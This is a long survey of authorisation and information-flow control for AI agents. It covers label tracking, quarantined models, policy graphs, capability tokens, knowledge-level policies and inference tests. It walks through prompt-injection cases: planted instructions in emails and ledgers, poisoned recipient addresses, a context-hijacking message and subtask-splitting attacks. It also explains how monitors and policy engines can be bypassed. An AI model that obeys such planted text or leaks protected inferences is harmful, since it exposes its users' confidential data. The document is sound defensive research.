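Query auditing requires knowing what each answer means, which is rarely possible with emails and documents. Label tracking, also known as information-flow control, needs less information. It marks data at the source, carries the marks to everything an agent derives from that data, and checks them before anything leaves the system. It descends from the flow controls that Denning and Denning described.

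### How labels combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present Fides, a Microsoft system that gives every piece of data two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read it. The integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source or from one that an outsider could have written to. Anything derived from two pieces of data gets a label at least as strict as both:

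```
readers(result)   =  people who may read both inputs
trusted(result)   =  yes, only if both inputs are trusted
```

If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

The purchasing assistant from earlier shows what this does to a run. A clerk asks it to check whether a supplier's proposed delivery date fits the production plan, and to reply to the supplier. In the simplest version of the system, the model reads everything in one context, and the labels develop like this:

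| Item | Its own label | Label of the whole context |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's request | Anyone may read; trusted | Anyone may read; trusted |
| Supplier's email | Clerk and supplier; untrusted | Clerk and supplier; untrusted |
| Production plan | Clerk and planners; trusted | Clerk only; untrusted |
| Reply to the supplier | Clerk only; untrusted | Clerk only; untrusted |

Before the mail tool runs, the policy engine can apply two checks. One requires a consequential call, such as sending an email, to depend only on trusted data. The other requires every recipient to have permission to read the data the message is based on. The reply fails the first check because an outsider wrote part of the context, and the second because the supplier is not allowed to read the production plan. The engine therefore blocks the email. A per-action check would have approved every call, since the clerk is allowed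 to open both sources and write to the supplier.

Each check alone leaves a gap. With only the check on readers, hidden instructions in the supplier's email could still make the agent send something, although only to people who may read the data behind it. With only the check on trust, the agent could send the plan to an outsider as long as nothing untrusted had entered the context. An agent could make such a disclosure by mistake, for example by including a customer's payment history in an email to a courier. Costa and colleagues' reasoning that the disclosure can be assumed to be intentional is therefore doubtful, and they acknowledge elsewhere that models make harmful errors even when all the data is trusted.

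The engine would also block a reply that said only "Thank you, we have received your message." Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context a language model used to write a sentence, so this version of the system treats the sentence as derived from all of them. As the run continues, labels accumulate in the context and the agent can do less, a problem security researchers call label creep.

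Someone also has to supply the first labels. A system can take an email's readers from its sender and recipient fields, but most documents have no equivalent. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, assume that developers will provide the labels and the policy, and acknowledge that this is a burden and an open problem. They also warn that a tool can lose a label. If one tool is allowed to send private data to the user, and another returns her sent messages labelled as public, the agent can get private data relabelled as public by sending it to her and reading it back.

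### Keeping labels from spreading

One way to stop a document from restricting the rest of a run is to keep it out of the main model's context. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, does this with two models. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how a privileged model turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short program. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When a step involves reading untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address. An instruction hidden in the text therefore can't add a step to the plan.

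The hidden text can still corrupt a value. Suppose the program reads a chat channel, extracts Bob's email address and sends him the time of a meeting. An attacker who posts a false address in the channel receives the message, even though the program runs exactly as written. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and runs a policy function before each tool call. A suitable policy would block messages to addresses taken from an untrusted channel. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also lists altered recipients and file names as attacks the tags are meant to stop.

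Fides lets its main model plan as it goes. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the current context, Fides stores it as a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If a user asks the agent to forward her three latest emails to a colleague, the model can pass the variable to the messaging tool without seeing the emails. The context stays trusted, while the forwarded text keeps its stricter label. An operator can then require a trusted choice of recipient but accept a message body that an outsider wrote. If the task needs a summary, a quarantined model writes one and stores it in another variable. An attacker could still corrupt that summary, for example by instructing the quarantined model to leave it empty, but could not change who receives it.

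RTBAS, the system Zhong and colleagues built, keeps a single context but hides parts of it at each step:

1. A screener marks the parts of the history that matter for the next action.
2. The system combines the labels of those parts.
3. It blanks out every other part that has a stricter label than the combination.
4. The model proposes a tool call from what remains.
5. If the policy doesn't allow a call with that combined label, the system asks the user.

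The screener can be a second language model or a small neural network. The network uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affected the output. It was right in only 81% of test cases, but a screener's errors don't release data. If the screener overlooks a confidential document, the system blanks the document out, which may spoil the task because the model can't use it. If the screener marks too much, the user gets an unnecessary request for confirmation.

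Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, replace the single running label with a graph. Their system, FORGE, records every message, tool call and result, and links each one to the earlier events it may depend on. Rules in Datalog, a query language that can follow such links through any number of steps, decide whether an action may go ahead. In plain words, one set of rules comes to this:

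```
an event is tainted     if it is untrusted input
                        or depends on a tainted event
an event has a secret   if it is sensitive input
                        or depends on an event that has a secret

refuse an action        if it sends data outside
                        and is tainted
                        and has a secret
```

In FORGE's example, a user asks for a summary of a vendor's document that contains a hidden instruction. The agent reads the document, opens a sensitive internal file, and then tries to email an outsider. FORGE traces the email back to both files and refuses to send it. The rule applies only when the email traces back to both untrusted and sensitive data, so it is looser than Fides's check on readers. An agent that had read nothing untrusted could still email the sensitive file to an outsider, so the rule protects more against hijacking than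 against careless disclosure.

The graph is most useful when several agents work at once, because what one agent reads restricts another only if information has passed between them. Within a single agent, it does little to limit label creep, since FORGE treats each reply as dependent on the whole history the model received. Palumbo and colleagues therefore wrote rules for individual arguments, which check whether the user requested the action and whether its destination came from an acceptable source. These rules can approve a requested payment even after the agent has read an untrusted page, and in their tests the agent finished more tasks under these rules than under a policy modelled on Fides.

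FORGE appears to be a later version of PCAS. Uchibeke reports that PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models, with no violations in the monitored runs. The other 7% presumably reflects something other than violations, such as tasks the agents failed to complete correctly. These figures are second-hand, and they measure only compliance with the rules the developers wrote. FORGE's guarantee has the same limit, since Palumbo and colleagues state that it does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

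### Restrictions that depend on earlier actions

A policy can also use the history of a run without following data through the model. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, proposes such a design for Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure. Whatever a task has already touched can only reduce what it may still do. Silverlock's example is an agent that checks a payment processor's report against a company's ledgers every night:

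1. Before the task starts, the system fixes the most it may do in the next ten minutes. It may fetch the report, read two ledgers, open a support case with the processor and post a summary to the finance team.
2. The agent fetches the report, which the policy classes as protected. The harness, the software that carries out the agent's tool calls, holds the report back while the system withdraws access to the processor and its support desk.
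3. Once every component has confirmed the change, the harness releases the report to the model. The agent then reads the ledgers.
4. A note in one ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to obey, and the harness refuses because the task no longer has that permission.

Silverlock calls this mechanism the Trust Ratchet. As with the Chinese Wall, reading one thing closes off another, but here the restriction applies to a task instead of a person. The protection doesn't depend on working out which words in the support case came from the report, so it would work even if the model paraphrased or translated the report.

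The drawback of this simplicity is that an agent that finds a real discrepancy can no longer ask the processor to explain it, and no human can restore the permission during the task. Someone has to authorise a new task, and the report can enter that task only under restrictions at least as strict, unless an authorised step lowers its classification. Silverlock accepts that broad rules will block harmless work and suggests using the refusals as evidence for improving later tasks. The paper describes a design and reports no measurements of how often this would happen.

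The design also assumes that the agent acts for one person or under one fixed authority in each task. Suppose Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, and both use an agent in the same channel. If the agent answers Bob from a discussion that drew on the figures, it may disclose them. If it uses only what both may read, it becomes less useful to Alice. Silverlock suggests labelling each item and comparing the labels with the permissions of whoever is asking, but does not claim that anyone has made this work from start to finish.

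*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) restricts combinations of permissions directly. Before each tool call, the agent must obtain a capability, a signed token that permits one kind of action on one resource for a short time. The policy engine refuses to issue a token that would complete a forbidden combination with those the agent already holds in the session. For example, an operator could forbid a session from having access to both salary records and outside email.

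A policy can require earlier steps as well as forbid them. In a sample policy for a bank, an agent may send money only if it already holds permission to check the balance. The token lasts 30 seconds and covers one transfer. The policy also protects the recipient's name, so the engine rejects a recipient who appears only in untrusted text, such as the description of an earlier payment. The transfer may go ahead if the user named that recipient in her request.

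A rule limiting which permissions an agent can hold at the same time does not fully account for what the agent has learned. A token to read a salary may expire in seconds, but the salary stays in the model's context. For the rule to prevent a read followed by a send, the engine would have to count expired tokens as well as current ones.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also provide an analyser that checks the policy before use. It lists the ways an agent could get both access to sensitive data and a means of sending it out, and finds legitimate jobs that the rules make impossible. This is useful because preventing leaks often conflicts with allowing legitimate jobs, as it does for the purchasing assistant.

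Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check rules about the order of events before a run begins. Their checker maps the possible paths through the privileged model's program and tests each one against the rules. For example, a rule might allow an agent to disconnect a computer from the network only after the security team has approved it. If a path skips the approval, the checker returns that path and the model revises its program before calling any tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python, the language these programs use, has features that make such analysis difficult. CaMeL accepts only a restricted part of Python, which removes some of the difficulty. The checker may still reject a safe program, because it has to assume that a loop could stop after any number of rounds. CaMeL's ordinary checks still have to handle facts that emerge only during the run.

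### Declassification has to come from somewhere

Strict label tracking blocks even the answer the company wants the purchasing assistant to give, because whether the date is suitable depends on the production plan. Some rule has to release that answer without releasing the rest of the plan, and the systems differ mainly in who makes that decision and when.

In Fides, the policy's author can decide in advance which answers may be sent out by limiting their form. A quarantined model reads the email and the plan and answers the question "Does the date fit?", and the software lets it return only yes or no. Fides records this restriction in the answer's label. Since a yes or no carries at most one bit of information, the policy can allow it to be sent to the supplier even though the plan may not be. A free-text answer would have no such limit, so it would stay inside.

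This works for one answer but not necessarily for a series. Under Fides's rule for combining labels, two yes-or-no answers still have the type "yes or no", although together they can carry two bits. A supplier who proposed a new date every day could gradually reconstruct the plan, and each reply would pass the same check. Costa and colleagues point out that the system could also record the sequence of actions and check it against rules, which would make it possible to limit the number of answers, though somebody would still have to choose the limit.

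The idea also needs more testing. Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of their main benchmark tests because most of the tasks didn't need them. In those tests, Fides hid data in variables because the data was untrusted, never because it was confidential. The results are therefore better evidence that Fides resists planted instructions than that it releases the right amount of confidential data.

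When a call fails its check, RTBAS leaves the decision to the user. Zhong and colleagues give the example of someone who asks an agent to look up a recipe for lamingtons, an Australian cake, and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from a website that an attacker could have altered, so a strict rule about trust cannot approve the purchase. The user is well placed to judge it, because she asked for it and can see that the list contains cocoa and coconut. She may find it harder to tell whether an email reveals something about a production plan she has never read.

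In *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a separate verifier makes the decision. The system assigns every participant and every piece of information a single number, where a lower number means more trusted and more sensitive. A participant may read and act on information with its own number. It may read information with a higher number but needs the verifier's approval to act on it, and it may not read information with a lower number. To release something sensitive, the verifier removes or generalises details, exposes only what the task requires and logs its reasons. It can also give a participant more access after a long record of good behaviour.

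Using one number makes the rules easy to apply but combines trust and secrecy, which can vary independently. A supplier's confidential price offer is untrusted because an outsider wrote it, and secret because the supplier's competitors must not see it. In SAFEFLOW, the offer starts at its sender's level, which would let a competitor at the same level read it. Fides can represent both properties because it labels them separately. The verifier also has the hardest task, which is to judge whether the cleaned-up text still reveals the secret. A log of its reasons would help someone find a mistake later.

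In the Agent Access Model, the task's designer decides what the agent may output. The finance agent returns a status and some totals in a fixed format without free text, and a trusted program checks this result before posting it to the team. This leaves little room to smuggle out an account history, but it suits only tasks whose useful output someone can describe in advance.

Pandey and colleagues show that such a description has to cover a lot, even for a scheduling assistant. The policy has to separate free hours from the reasons for busy ones and specify which features of the output matter: the hours offered, any reasons given, the level of detail and the recipient. They expect realistic workflows to need substantial human judgement. An error in the specification changes which disclosures the system treats as violations.

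### Influence through the agent's choices

Labels follow data from a document into a message. An agent can also reveal a document's contents through what it decides to do after reading the document. Suppose a CaMeL-style program contains the step "if the production plan has a gap in November, request the supplier's standard price list." The request contains no text from the plan, because every word comes from the user's instruction. A tracker that follows only copied or derived text would let it through. If the supplier knows that the company sends this request only when there is a gap, it learns that November has one.

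Costa and colleagues say that Fides doesn't prevent this. It aims for explicit secrecy, a property that rules out forbidden transfers of data but doesn't stop an observer from inferring information from the order or choice of tool calls. Their model also excludes timing and the size of network messages. They consider this a practical compromise and note that the same one is found in other systems, including web browsers.

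The stricter alternative is to treat every later action as if it carried the secret. Costa and colleagues write that this would essentially forbid any call with a publicly visible effect after any call that might have read something confidential. Pandey and colleagues similarly conclude that it would reject nearly every disclosure made after the agent had read information its purpose didn't cover, whether or not that information affected the disclosure. For example, a scheduling assistant that had seen why its user was busy could no longer offer anyone a meeting.

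Sometimes the operator can avoid the choice by giving the agent less to read. If a calendar tool returned only free and busy hours, the scheduling assistant would not see why someone was busy and so could not reveal the reasons through its words or choices. Limiting what the purchasing assistant reads is harder, unless somebody builds a tool that answers questions about dates without exposing the plan.

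### Two internal documents and a restricted fact

In the dismissal example, the calendar entry and the badge list together identify the employee who is leaving. Suppose both are labelled "internal", so that all 16 employees may read them. The agent combines them, works out the name and prepares a message to a colleague. Fides's rule for readers gives:

```
calendar entry          all employees
badge list              all employees
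message with the name   all employees
```

The message passes one check because the colleague is an employee and the other because both sources are trusted, but only the owners and their accountant may know the name.

The labels were accurate and the system applied its rule correctly. The rule keeps only the people who may read both inputs, so when the two lists of permitted readers are identical, it removes nobody. If the lists differed, the combined list could be shorter and might exclude the colleague. But that exclusion would depend on who could open each document, not on what the documents revealed together.

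FORGE's rule about secrets doesn't apply here, because neither document counts as sensitive input. The Trust Ratchet isn't triggered either, unless the policy lists one of the reads as a protected event. The cases in TOP-Bench have the same structure, since no single tool result supports the sensitive conclusion. If an operator labelled each result only by what it revealed on its own, those labels would not cause a tracker to block the answer.

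An operator who has noticed the problem could use AgentCap to forbid any one session from having access to both documents, if the policy treats them as separate resources. The operator could also write a FORGE rule that refuses to send an ordinary employee any message that depends on both. But FORGE treats everything the model writes as dependent on its whole history, so the rule would also block "The small meeting room is free at three" if the agent had already opened both documents. Marking both documents as restricted from the start would hide the name, but the agent could then no longer answer ordinary questions about rooms and badges.

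These remedies also require someone to find the dangerous combination beforehand. A company with 1,000 internal documents has 499,500 pairs to check, not counting groups of three or changes to the documents. Most pairs imply nothing of interest, and labels don't help find the ones that do. A label records where data came from and who may read it, not what the data implies.

A fixed output format has a similar weakness. If the finance agent posts a running total each night, subtracting one night's total from the next can reveal a single payment, just as the payroll reports revealed a salary. Each report would have the approved format and recipients. Silverlock acknowledges that the Trust Ratchet does not prove that every permitted output is safe.

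Dependency tracking can list the sources behind a message, which a check on inference would need. FORGE's graph could show that the message to the colleague drew on the calendar entry and the badge list. To refuse that message and still allow the one about the meeting room, the policy would also have to identify the name as protected, specify who may learn it, and include a way to work out what the two sources reveal together.

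## The case for authorising knowledge, and what such a policy would contain

A policy with those parts would authorise knowledge as well as actions. OODA Loop's *The agent didn't leak anything it just figured something out* summarises an opinion column that argues for this. In the column's example, an agent with permission to read colleagues' calendars works out from them that a confidential deal is under way. It then adds "the deal is moving" to a briefing for someone who isn't cleared to know about it. The agent has opened no confidential document, and a check on each calendar read would approve every one. The column argues that the breach is the agent's conclusion, which no existing permission covers.

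### The argument and its premises

The general argument has three premises:

1. Some harms consist in a party coming to know something.
2. What a party knows depends on everything it has received.
3. A per-action check judges one call, without regard to earlier ones.

If all three are true, a per-action check cannot prevent these harms without also refusing useful calls.

The argument needs only a weaker version of the first premise, that an operator can prevent some harms only by controlling who comes to know something. This holds even if, as one could object, knowledge by itself hurts nobody and harm comes from what people do with it. A colleague who learns who is being dismissed may keep it to herself, but the owners can't control what she does next, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that revoking access cannot recall information already delivered. Their last chance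 to prevent any harm therefore comes before she learns the name.

The second premise is too broad. Anyone who receives a password knows it, regardless of earlier messages, and a filter that recognises the password can block the message. Earlier messages matter when a conclusion depends on several pieces of information. Tallam notes that this aggregation inference is especially hard to judge with agents, because a neural network combines the pieces and nobody has formally specified its behaviour. The agent may also find new sources as it works, and the requester may not know which of them contributed to the conclusion. Tallam cites an attack that splits a request into harmless-looking subtasks that together violate the policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios, which are too few for a reliable rate but enough to show that the problem is real.

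The third premise is true by definition, but actual systems don't always fit the definition. The authorisation judge in *ToolFence* (2026) is a language model that receives one proposed call at a time, together with the user's request, and decides whether the request requires that action. The system can also send it up to twelve recent calls, in which case it is no longer a pure per-action check. It would still miss a calendar entry that the agent opened thirteen calls ago or in another run. It also decides whether the user asked for the action, and a user may ask for information he must not have. A longer history would help only if the judge also considered what the recipient could conclude from it.

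Suppose Tom, one of the company's 16 employees, can see the calendar entry and the badge list only through the agent. He asks whose badges expire this month. If he has never asked about the exit meeting, the answer leaves him with four candidates, but if he has, it gives him the name. The proposed call is identical in both cases, so a check that considers only the call must either allow both, revealing the name in the second case, or refuse both, blocking a harmless question in the first.

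This shows that the check needs a record of earlier disclosures. With that record, a rule against giving one person both documents would protect the name without any concept of knowledge. But a parking list or an order for a farewell cake might also identify the employee, and the owners would need a separate rule for each route. A rule about the name itself covers even routes that nobody has thought of, provided the system can recognise the inference. The case for authorising knowledge therefore depends on how good the available tests for inference are.

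### Objections

Checking outgoing messages could be early enough to prevent harm, since the agent harms nobody by drawing a conclusion that it never passes on. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor that sits between an agent and the outside world, supports this timing. Its monitor can act after the agent proposes an effect, as long as it acts before the effect becomes irreversible. But a filter that read each message separately would pass both of Tom's answers. To stop the second, it would need a record of the first and a way to combine them, which would make it a knowledge policy applied to outgoing messages.

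The filter would also have to cover more than messages. An agent that uses a hosted service to analyse records discloses them to that service, even if its report includes none of them. An agent can act on a secret without repeating it, for example by requesting details only of flats that its user's income would cover. In separate experiments, *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) checks for forbidden values copied exactly into tool calls and tests whether a user's income influences a less detailed output that doesn't state it.

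A second difficulty is that nobody can list every conclusion worth protecting. An incomplete list still protects what is on it, and the owners know that the dismissal is secret even if they can't say what might reveal it. Personal information is harder to list because people struggle to anticipate what a language model can infer from their text, as *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), a user study, notes. It proposes a checkpoint after the model has drawn an inference, where the user can see the evidence, correct or reject the claim, and approve its use for a particular recipient and purpose. The checkpoint needs no advance list, but it can cover only inferences that the system makes explicit. It also suits information about the user herself, so in the dismissal example it would mean asking the employee whether colleagues may learn that she is leaving.

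The list is also sensitive, because an entry that protects "the identity of the employee being dismissed" reveals to whoever maintains the policy that a dismissal is coming. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) warns that refusing every action that no rule permits does not limit how much of an action's content the policy engine sees, and that showing the engine more is itself a disclosure. An engine that checks what an agent knows has to see nearly everything, so the owners of a secret would have to trust whoever runs the engine with it.

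A checker weaker than the agent will also miss inferences that the agent could draw, but the comparison with the recipient matters more, because he may paste everything he has received into a stronger model. The checker has one advantage over the recipient, which is that it is given the protected conclusion and only has to judge whether the evidence supports it, while he may not realise that there is anything to find. The defenders that Patil and colleagues tested had a list of sensitive combinations, which probably explains part of their success. But the checker loses this advantage if the recipient already suspects a dismissal, and he can also run old messages through newer models. An inference test can therefore make a leak less likely but cannot rule one out.

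Finally, many serious harms, such as the deletion of a database, have little to do with what an agent knows. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo, and a sub-agent with a $1,500 limit prepares to charge her card $847. The system has to check the amount, the destination, the card and whether she has cancelled the request. The review rates the risk from combined information as low in this case. An operator with a knowledge policy would therefore still need action checks, partly to stop the agent from bypassing that policy.

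Actions that are each permitted can also add up to harm. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a user who authorises one purchase. Her agent passes the job to two others, each with permission to buy one item. Both stay within their limits, but she ends up with two items. The remedy is a shared allowance from which each agent must reserve an item before buying. The system can enforce this by keeping track of reservations, without judging what anyone knows.

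### A policy for the dismissal

For the dismissal, the owners might write:

```
protected conclusion   which employee is being dismissed

who may know           the owners, for any purpose
                       the accountant, to settle final pay

limit for others       no more than a 1/3 probability
                       for any employee

record                 the sources the agent has read, and what
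                       each recipient has received, in all runs

test                   would this message, added to the record,
                       take the recipient above the limit?

response if it would   generalise or redact, if that still
                       serves the task
                       otherwise ask an owner
                       if no owner replies, refuse

ends                   when the owners announce the dismissal
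```

The purpose field still restricts the accountant when a limit on knowledge no longer can. *DelegateGuard* (2026) shows how software might enforce it. A trusted component turns the user's task into a permission that specifies purposes, operations, data labels and destinations, and a monitor rejects any proposed action that falls outside them. The permission therefore doesn't depend on how the model describes its task. But somebody still has to describe the task accurately, and the monitor can't detect what the accountant does with the name afterwards.

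The record covers both what the agent has read, which shows which sources could have shaped a message, and what each recipient has received, which shows what they could combine that message with. Both parts have to carry over between runs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called GAAP that already keeps a history of disclosures across tasks. Such a record would be among the company's most sensitive files, since it would contain everything the agent had told anyone.

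Suppose Tom first asks why the small meeting room is unavailable on Thursday. The agent opens the calendar entry and drafts a reply saying that somebody from finance has an exit meeting there. The reply would leave Tom with four candidates, each with a probability of 1/4. This is below the limit, so the system sends the reply and records it.

The next day, in a new run, Tom has to order replacement badges and asks whose expire this month. The agent drafts a list of four names, only one of them from finance. Combined with the calendar entry on record, the list would raise her probability of being the person dismissed to 1. The system generalises the reply to "Four badges expire this month", which is all Tom needs for the order and reveals nothing new about the dismissal. It would do the same whichever finance employee was on the list, so the change doesn't reveal who she is.

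The agent's first answer to Tom was more detailed than necessary. If it had told him only that the room was busy until four, he would still have been at 1/16 and could have learned the names the next day. Unnecessary details can use up the allowance for useful ones, so the agent should leave them out even when the limit permits them.

In the third call, an owner asks the agent to send the accountant the employee's name so that he can settle her final pay. The agent replies to an earlier email thread, which copies in the accountancy firm's shared inbox. The accountant is allowed to know the name, but the other people who read that inbox are not. The accountant needs the name, so the system asks an owner instead of removing it. The owner removes the shared inbox from the recipients and approves the email.

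The system has to put this question to someone already allowed to know the name, because the request for approval reveals it. A line in the thread claiming that the release is approved would not count, because its source has no authority to approve anything. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a bare "Allow this action?" is no help, and recommends showing the arguments, the kinds of data involved, the sources that influenced the action, and alternatives such as editing or narrowing the action. In this case the owner could see the extra recipient and remove it.

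The owners also have to decide whether Tom has his own record. Separate records would allow collusion, as they do in databases, so a single record for the whole staff would be more realistic in a company of 16. But Tom's questions would then limit what his colleagues could ask.

Redacted answers raise another difficulty, which one of Tallam's examples illustrates. An analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. The retrieval agent can open the deal's shared files but not a restricted workspace containing a memo about another possible liability. Tallam says the analyst may be entitled to a partial summary, but not to one presented as complete. Yet adding the note "one memo withheld" would reveal that the memo exists. A standard warning on every summary that it may omit restricted material would reveal less, though readers would probably learn to ignore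 it.

### Everyone who will see the answer

The shared inbox is a small example of a common problem. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) repeats a scenario from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a Slack channel, where it works with her credentials. A junior analyst asks for the third-quarter compensation budget. The agent opens several files that the officer is allowed to read, including a schedule of executive salaries, and posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's pay to the whole channel.

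Kolhe's remedy is audience-aware authorisation, in which the system works out who will see the answer before the agent retrieves anything. It then issues the agent credentials for only the information that every member of the channel may read, so the salary schedule never reaches the model. Kolhe prefers this to scanning the finished answer for sensitive data, which catches the problem only after the agent has retrieved the data.

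Kolhe works for Okta, whose version of the article names the products that it says can do this. The approach makes sense on its own merits, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Kolhe presents four serious flaws found in 2025, including EchoLeak, as cases of authorised retrieval followed by an unchecked output. In three of them, the data went through a link to an attacker's server, which would not have appeared on a list of channel members. In the fourth, the attacker impersonated a legitimate user, so the system would have calculated permissions for the wrong person. The flaws show that checking retrieval isn't enough, but comparing the members' permissions would not have stopped them by itself.

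Like label tracking, the method relies on permissions to read sources, so it would fail to protect the name because every employee may read both documents. A knowledge policy can use the same list of recipients but must test what each recipient could conclude. The answer is safe only if it is safe to show to the best-informed recipient. Slack channels make this harder because their membership changes, and someone who joins next week can usually read this week's messages.

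### Where to enforce the policy

A system can intervene before the agent reads a source, before the data enters the model's context, or before anything leaves the system. A check before reading protects most strongly, since the agent can't disclose what it never opened. But this check happens before anyone knows what the agent will say, so blocking access to a private calendar entry would also stop the agent from opening it just to find out when a room is free.

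*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) tested the second approach, which it calls data minimisation. The design uses two language models. The first, the minimiser, sees the task and all of the user's information, and selects the facts that the task requires. The second has only those facts and talks to the outside party. No message from outside reaches the minimiser, so the outside party can't influence the selection. If the outside party has a good reason for wanting more, as a doctor's office might, the agent asks the user.

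The attack they had in mind is context hijacking, in which the outside party invents a situation that would justify disclosure. In one example, an agent is booking a restaurant table and receives a message saying that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless it reveals the user's age. The experiment used 20 invented people with 26 facts each, and eight tasks such as booking a table or a doctor's appointment. On an easier subset of 20 facts and six tasks, two of the four models performed as follows:

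| Model | Design | Private facts withheld, ordinary questions | Private facts withheld, hijacking questions | Appropriate facts shared, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Single model | 94.4% | 45.2% | 98.9% |
| Gemini Ultra | AirGapAgent | 97.2% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4 | Single model | 93.8% | 31.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4 | AirGapAgent | 97.0% | 86.8% | 78.9% |

Newer models might not fall for such a crude story, but the separation would still help against more convincing ones. GPT-4's minimiser seems to have passed on some facts it should have withheld, and the hijacking questions then extracted them. Gemini Ultra had also produced the labels of what was appropriate to share, which gave it an advantage. Some of those labels are questionable, including one that allows an agent to reveal holiday preferences to a recruiter.

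The design depends heavily on how precisely the user describes the task. The minimiser withheld 96.8% of private facts when it received a specific scenario, but only 68.6% when it received a general area such as "recommend". A vague purpose field would probably weaken a knowledge policy in the same way.

AirGapAgent also doesn't test what the permitted facts reveal together. The minimiser checks each fact's relevance to the task, but Bagdasarian and colleagues note that an email address containing a person's full name could help a reader guess that person's gender or ethnicity. They allowed the outside party only one question per conversation, so the experiment doesn't measure how disclosures accumulate. In the dismissal example, a minimiser would probably let the agent see the badge list, since Tom's question is about badges.

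A check just before disclosure can be the most precise, because the system then has the exact words and the intended recipients. But by then the model has already read the secret, which may have influenced its choices. The check must also cover every route out of the system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a similar trade-off for action checks: moving a control away from the model and closer to the protected resource makes it harder to bypass but leaves it with little information about the task.

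Restrictions can also be lost between the written policy and the credential issued from it. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a user allows her agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The policy records this limit correctly, but the credential grants only a general permission to send mail, so the mail service would accept it for a message to anyone. A limit on knowledge would be even harder to express in a credential, so the system that keeps the record probably has to approve each message itself.

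For most tasks, it would make sense to combine minimisation with a check before disclosure. Minimisation reduces what the agent can reveal, including details that would use up a recipient's allowance. The check deals with combinations of details that the task requires.

### How to test what a recipient could conclude

The test is the hardest part of the policy to build. There are four main ways to do it:

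| Test | In the dismissal example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Listed combinations | Tom may not receive both the calendar entry and the badge list | Misses combinations that nobody listed |
| Disclosure budget | Each source costs two bits, and Tom may receive about 2.4 | Someone has to price each disclosure |
| Logical rules | The person leaving works in the department on the calendar and has an expiring badge | Someone has to turn text into facts |
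| Second model | A separate model reads Tom's record and the new message, and guesses who is leaving | It can be wrong, or an attacker can manipulate it |

Listed combinations are easy to audit and give the same result every time. The owners could immediately list the combination of the two documents they know about, but they would get no warning about the farewell cake.

The budget in the table comes from the owners' limit. Going from a probability of 1/16 to 1/3 takes about 2.4 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 16/3, so Tom can receive one two-bit source but not two. Pandey and colleagues' cumulative guard is a simpler budget that works because its task has an agreed limit on disclosure. It is harder to assign bit counts to ordinary text. A simple count would also add another two bits if Tom heard about the same meeting twice, although he would learn nothing new.

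Logical rules can find conclusions that depend on several steps. *FAVA* (2026) turns a run's events into a graph and passes it to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be met. One of its rules lets an agent commit code only if an earlier event shows that the tests passed. The graph also marks whether each link was observed, came from policy or was only inferred, which would help separate guesses from facts. FAVA's rules cover data flow and agents' permissions, so to protect the name, somebody would have to add facts about departments and badges and the rule that connects them.

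A second model needs no such translation, since it can read the messages as the recipient would. The theory of mind defence of Patil and colleagues works this way and stopped most attacks. TOP-Bench's judge is also encouraging, though people disagreed with about one in ten of its decisions, which is a lot for a model that would decide what to let through.

The second model's estimate wouldn't be a real calculation of probability, so the owners shouldn't treat a reported 30% as safely below their limit of 1/3. An attacker could also manipulate the second model, which is Uchibeke's objection to screening models. It would therefore be safer if the second model could block messages that the fixed rules permit but could never approve one that they forbid. A mistake or manipulation could then cause a missed inference or an unnecessary refusal, but could not weaken the protection that the rules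 already provided.

### What researchers have proposed so far

Tallam gives the clearest list of what an organisation would need to authorise a whole workflow:

1. Each agent has its own identity and limited permissions.
2. Agents pass on authority explicitly, within limits and on the record.
3. The system checks authorisation at every retrieval of data.
4. The policy can restrict which sources may be combined for a given person, and the system enforces this before returning the result.
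5. A single record covers the whole workflow, and a reviewer can understand it without other evidence.
6. The organisation chooses whether to check permissions at the start, at each access or on completion.
7. After a violation, the system can find every result that depended on it.

The fourth requirement comes closest to authorising knowledge, but it covers only listed combinations of sources. Tallam says the general problem of aggregation inference remains unsolved. In the commercial system that the paper cites as evidence, the software gave a user access under a broader scope when a session failed to connect to a particular workspace, instead of refusing the request. This shows that authorisation can fail without an attacker, but the failure did not involve inference.

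*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* rates ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements of its own. Limits on aggregation are the only requirement for which no family scores above "partial". Information-flow control and provenance records score "partial", and the other eight families score "none". Two authors rated the mechanisms independently, then resolved their disagreements. The paper concludes that closing the gap requires a new kind of reasoning about sequences of actions. Every tool call would still need a decision, but that decision would take earlier reads and delegations into account. Silverlock takes a similar middle position, that a system should authorise every action against the task and its accumulated state.

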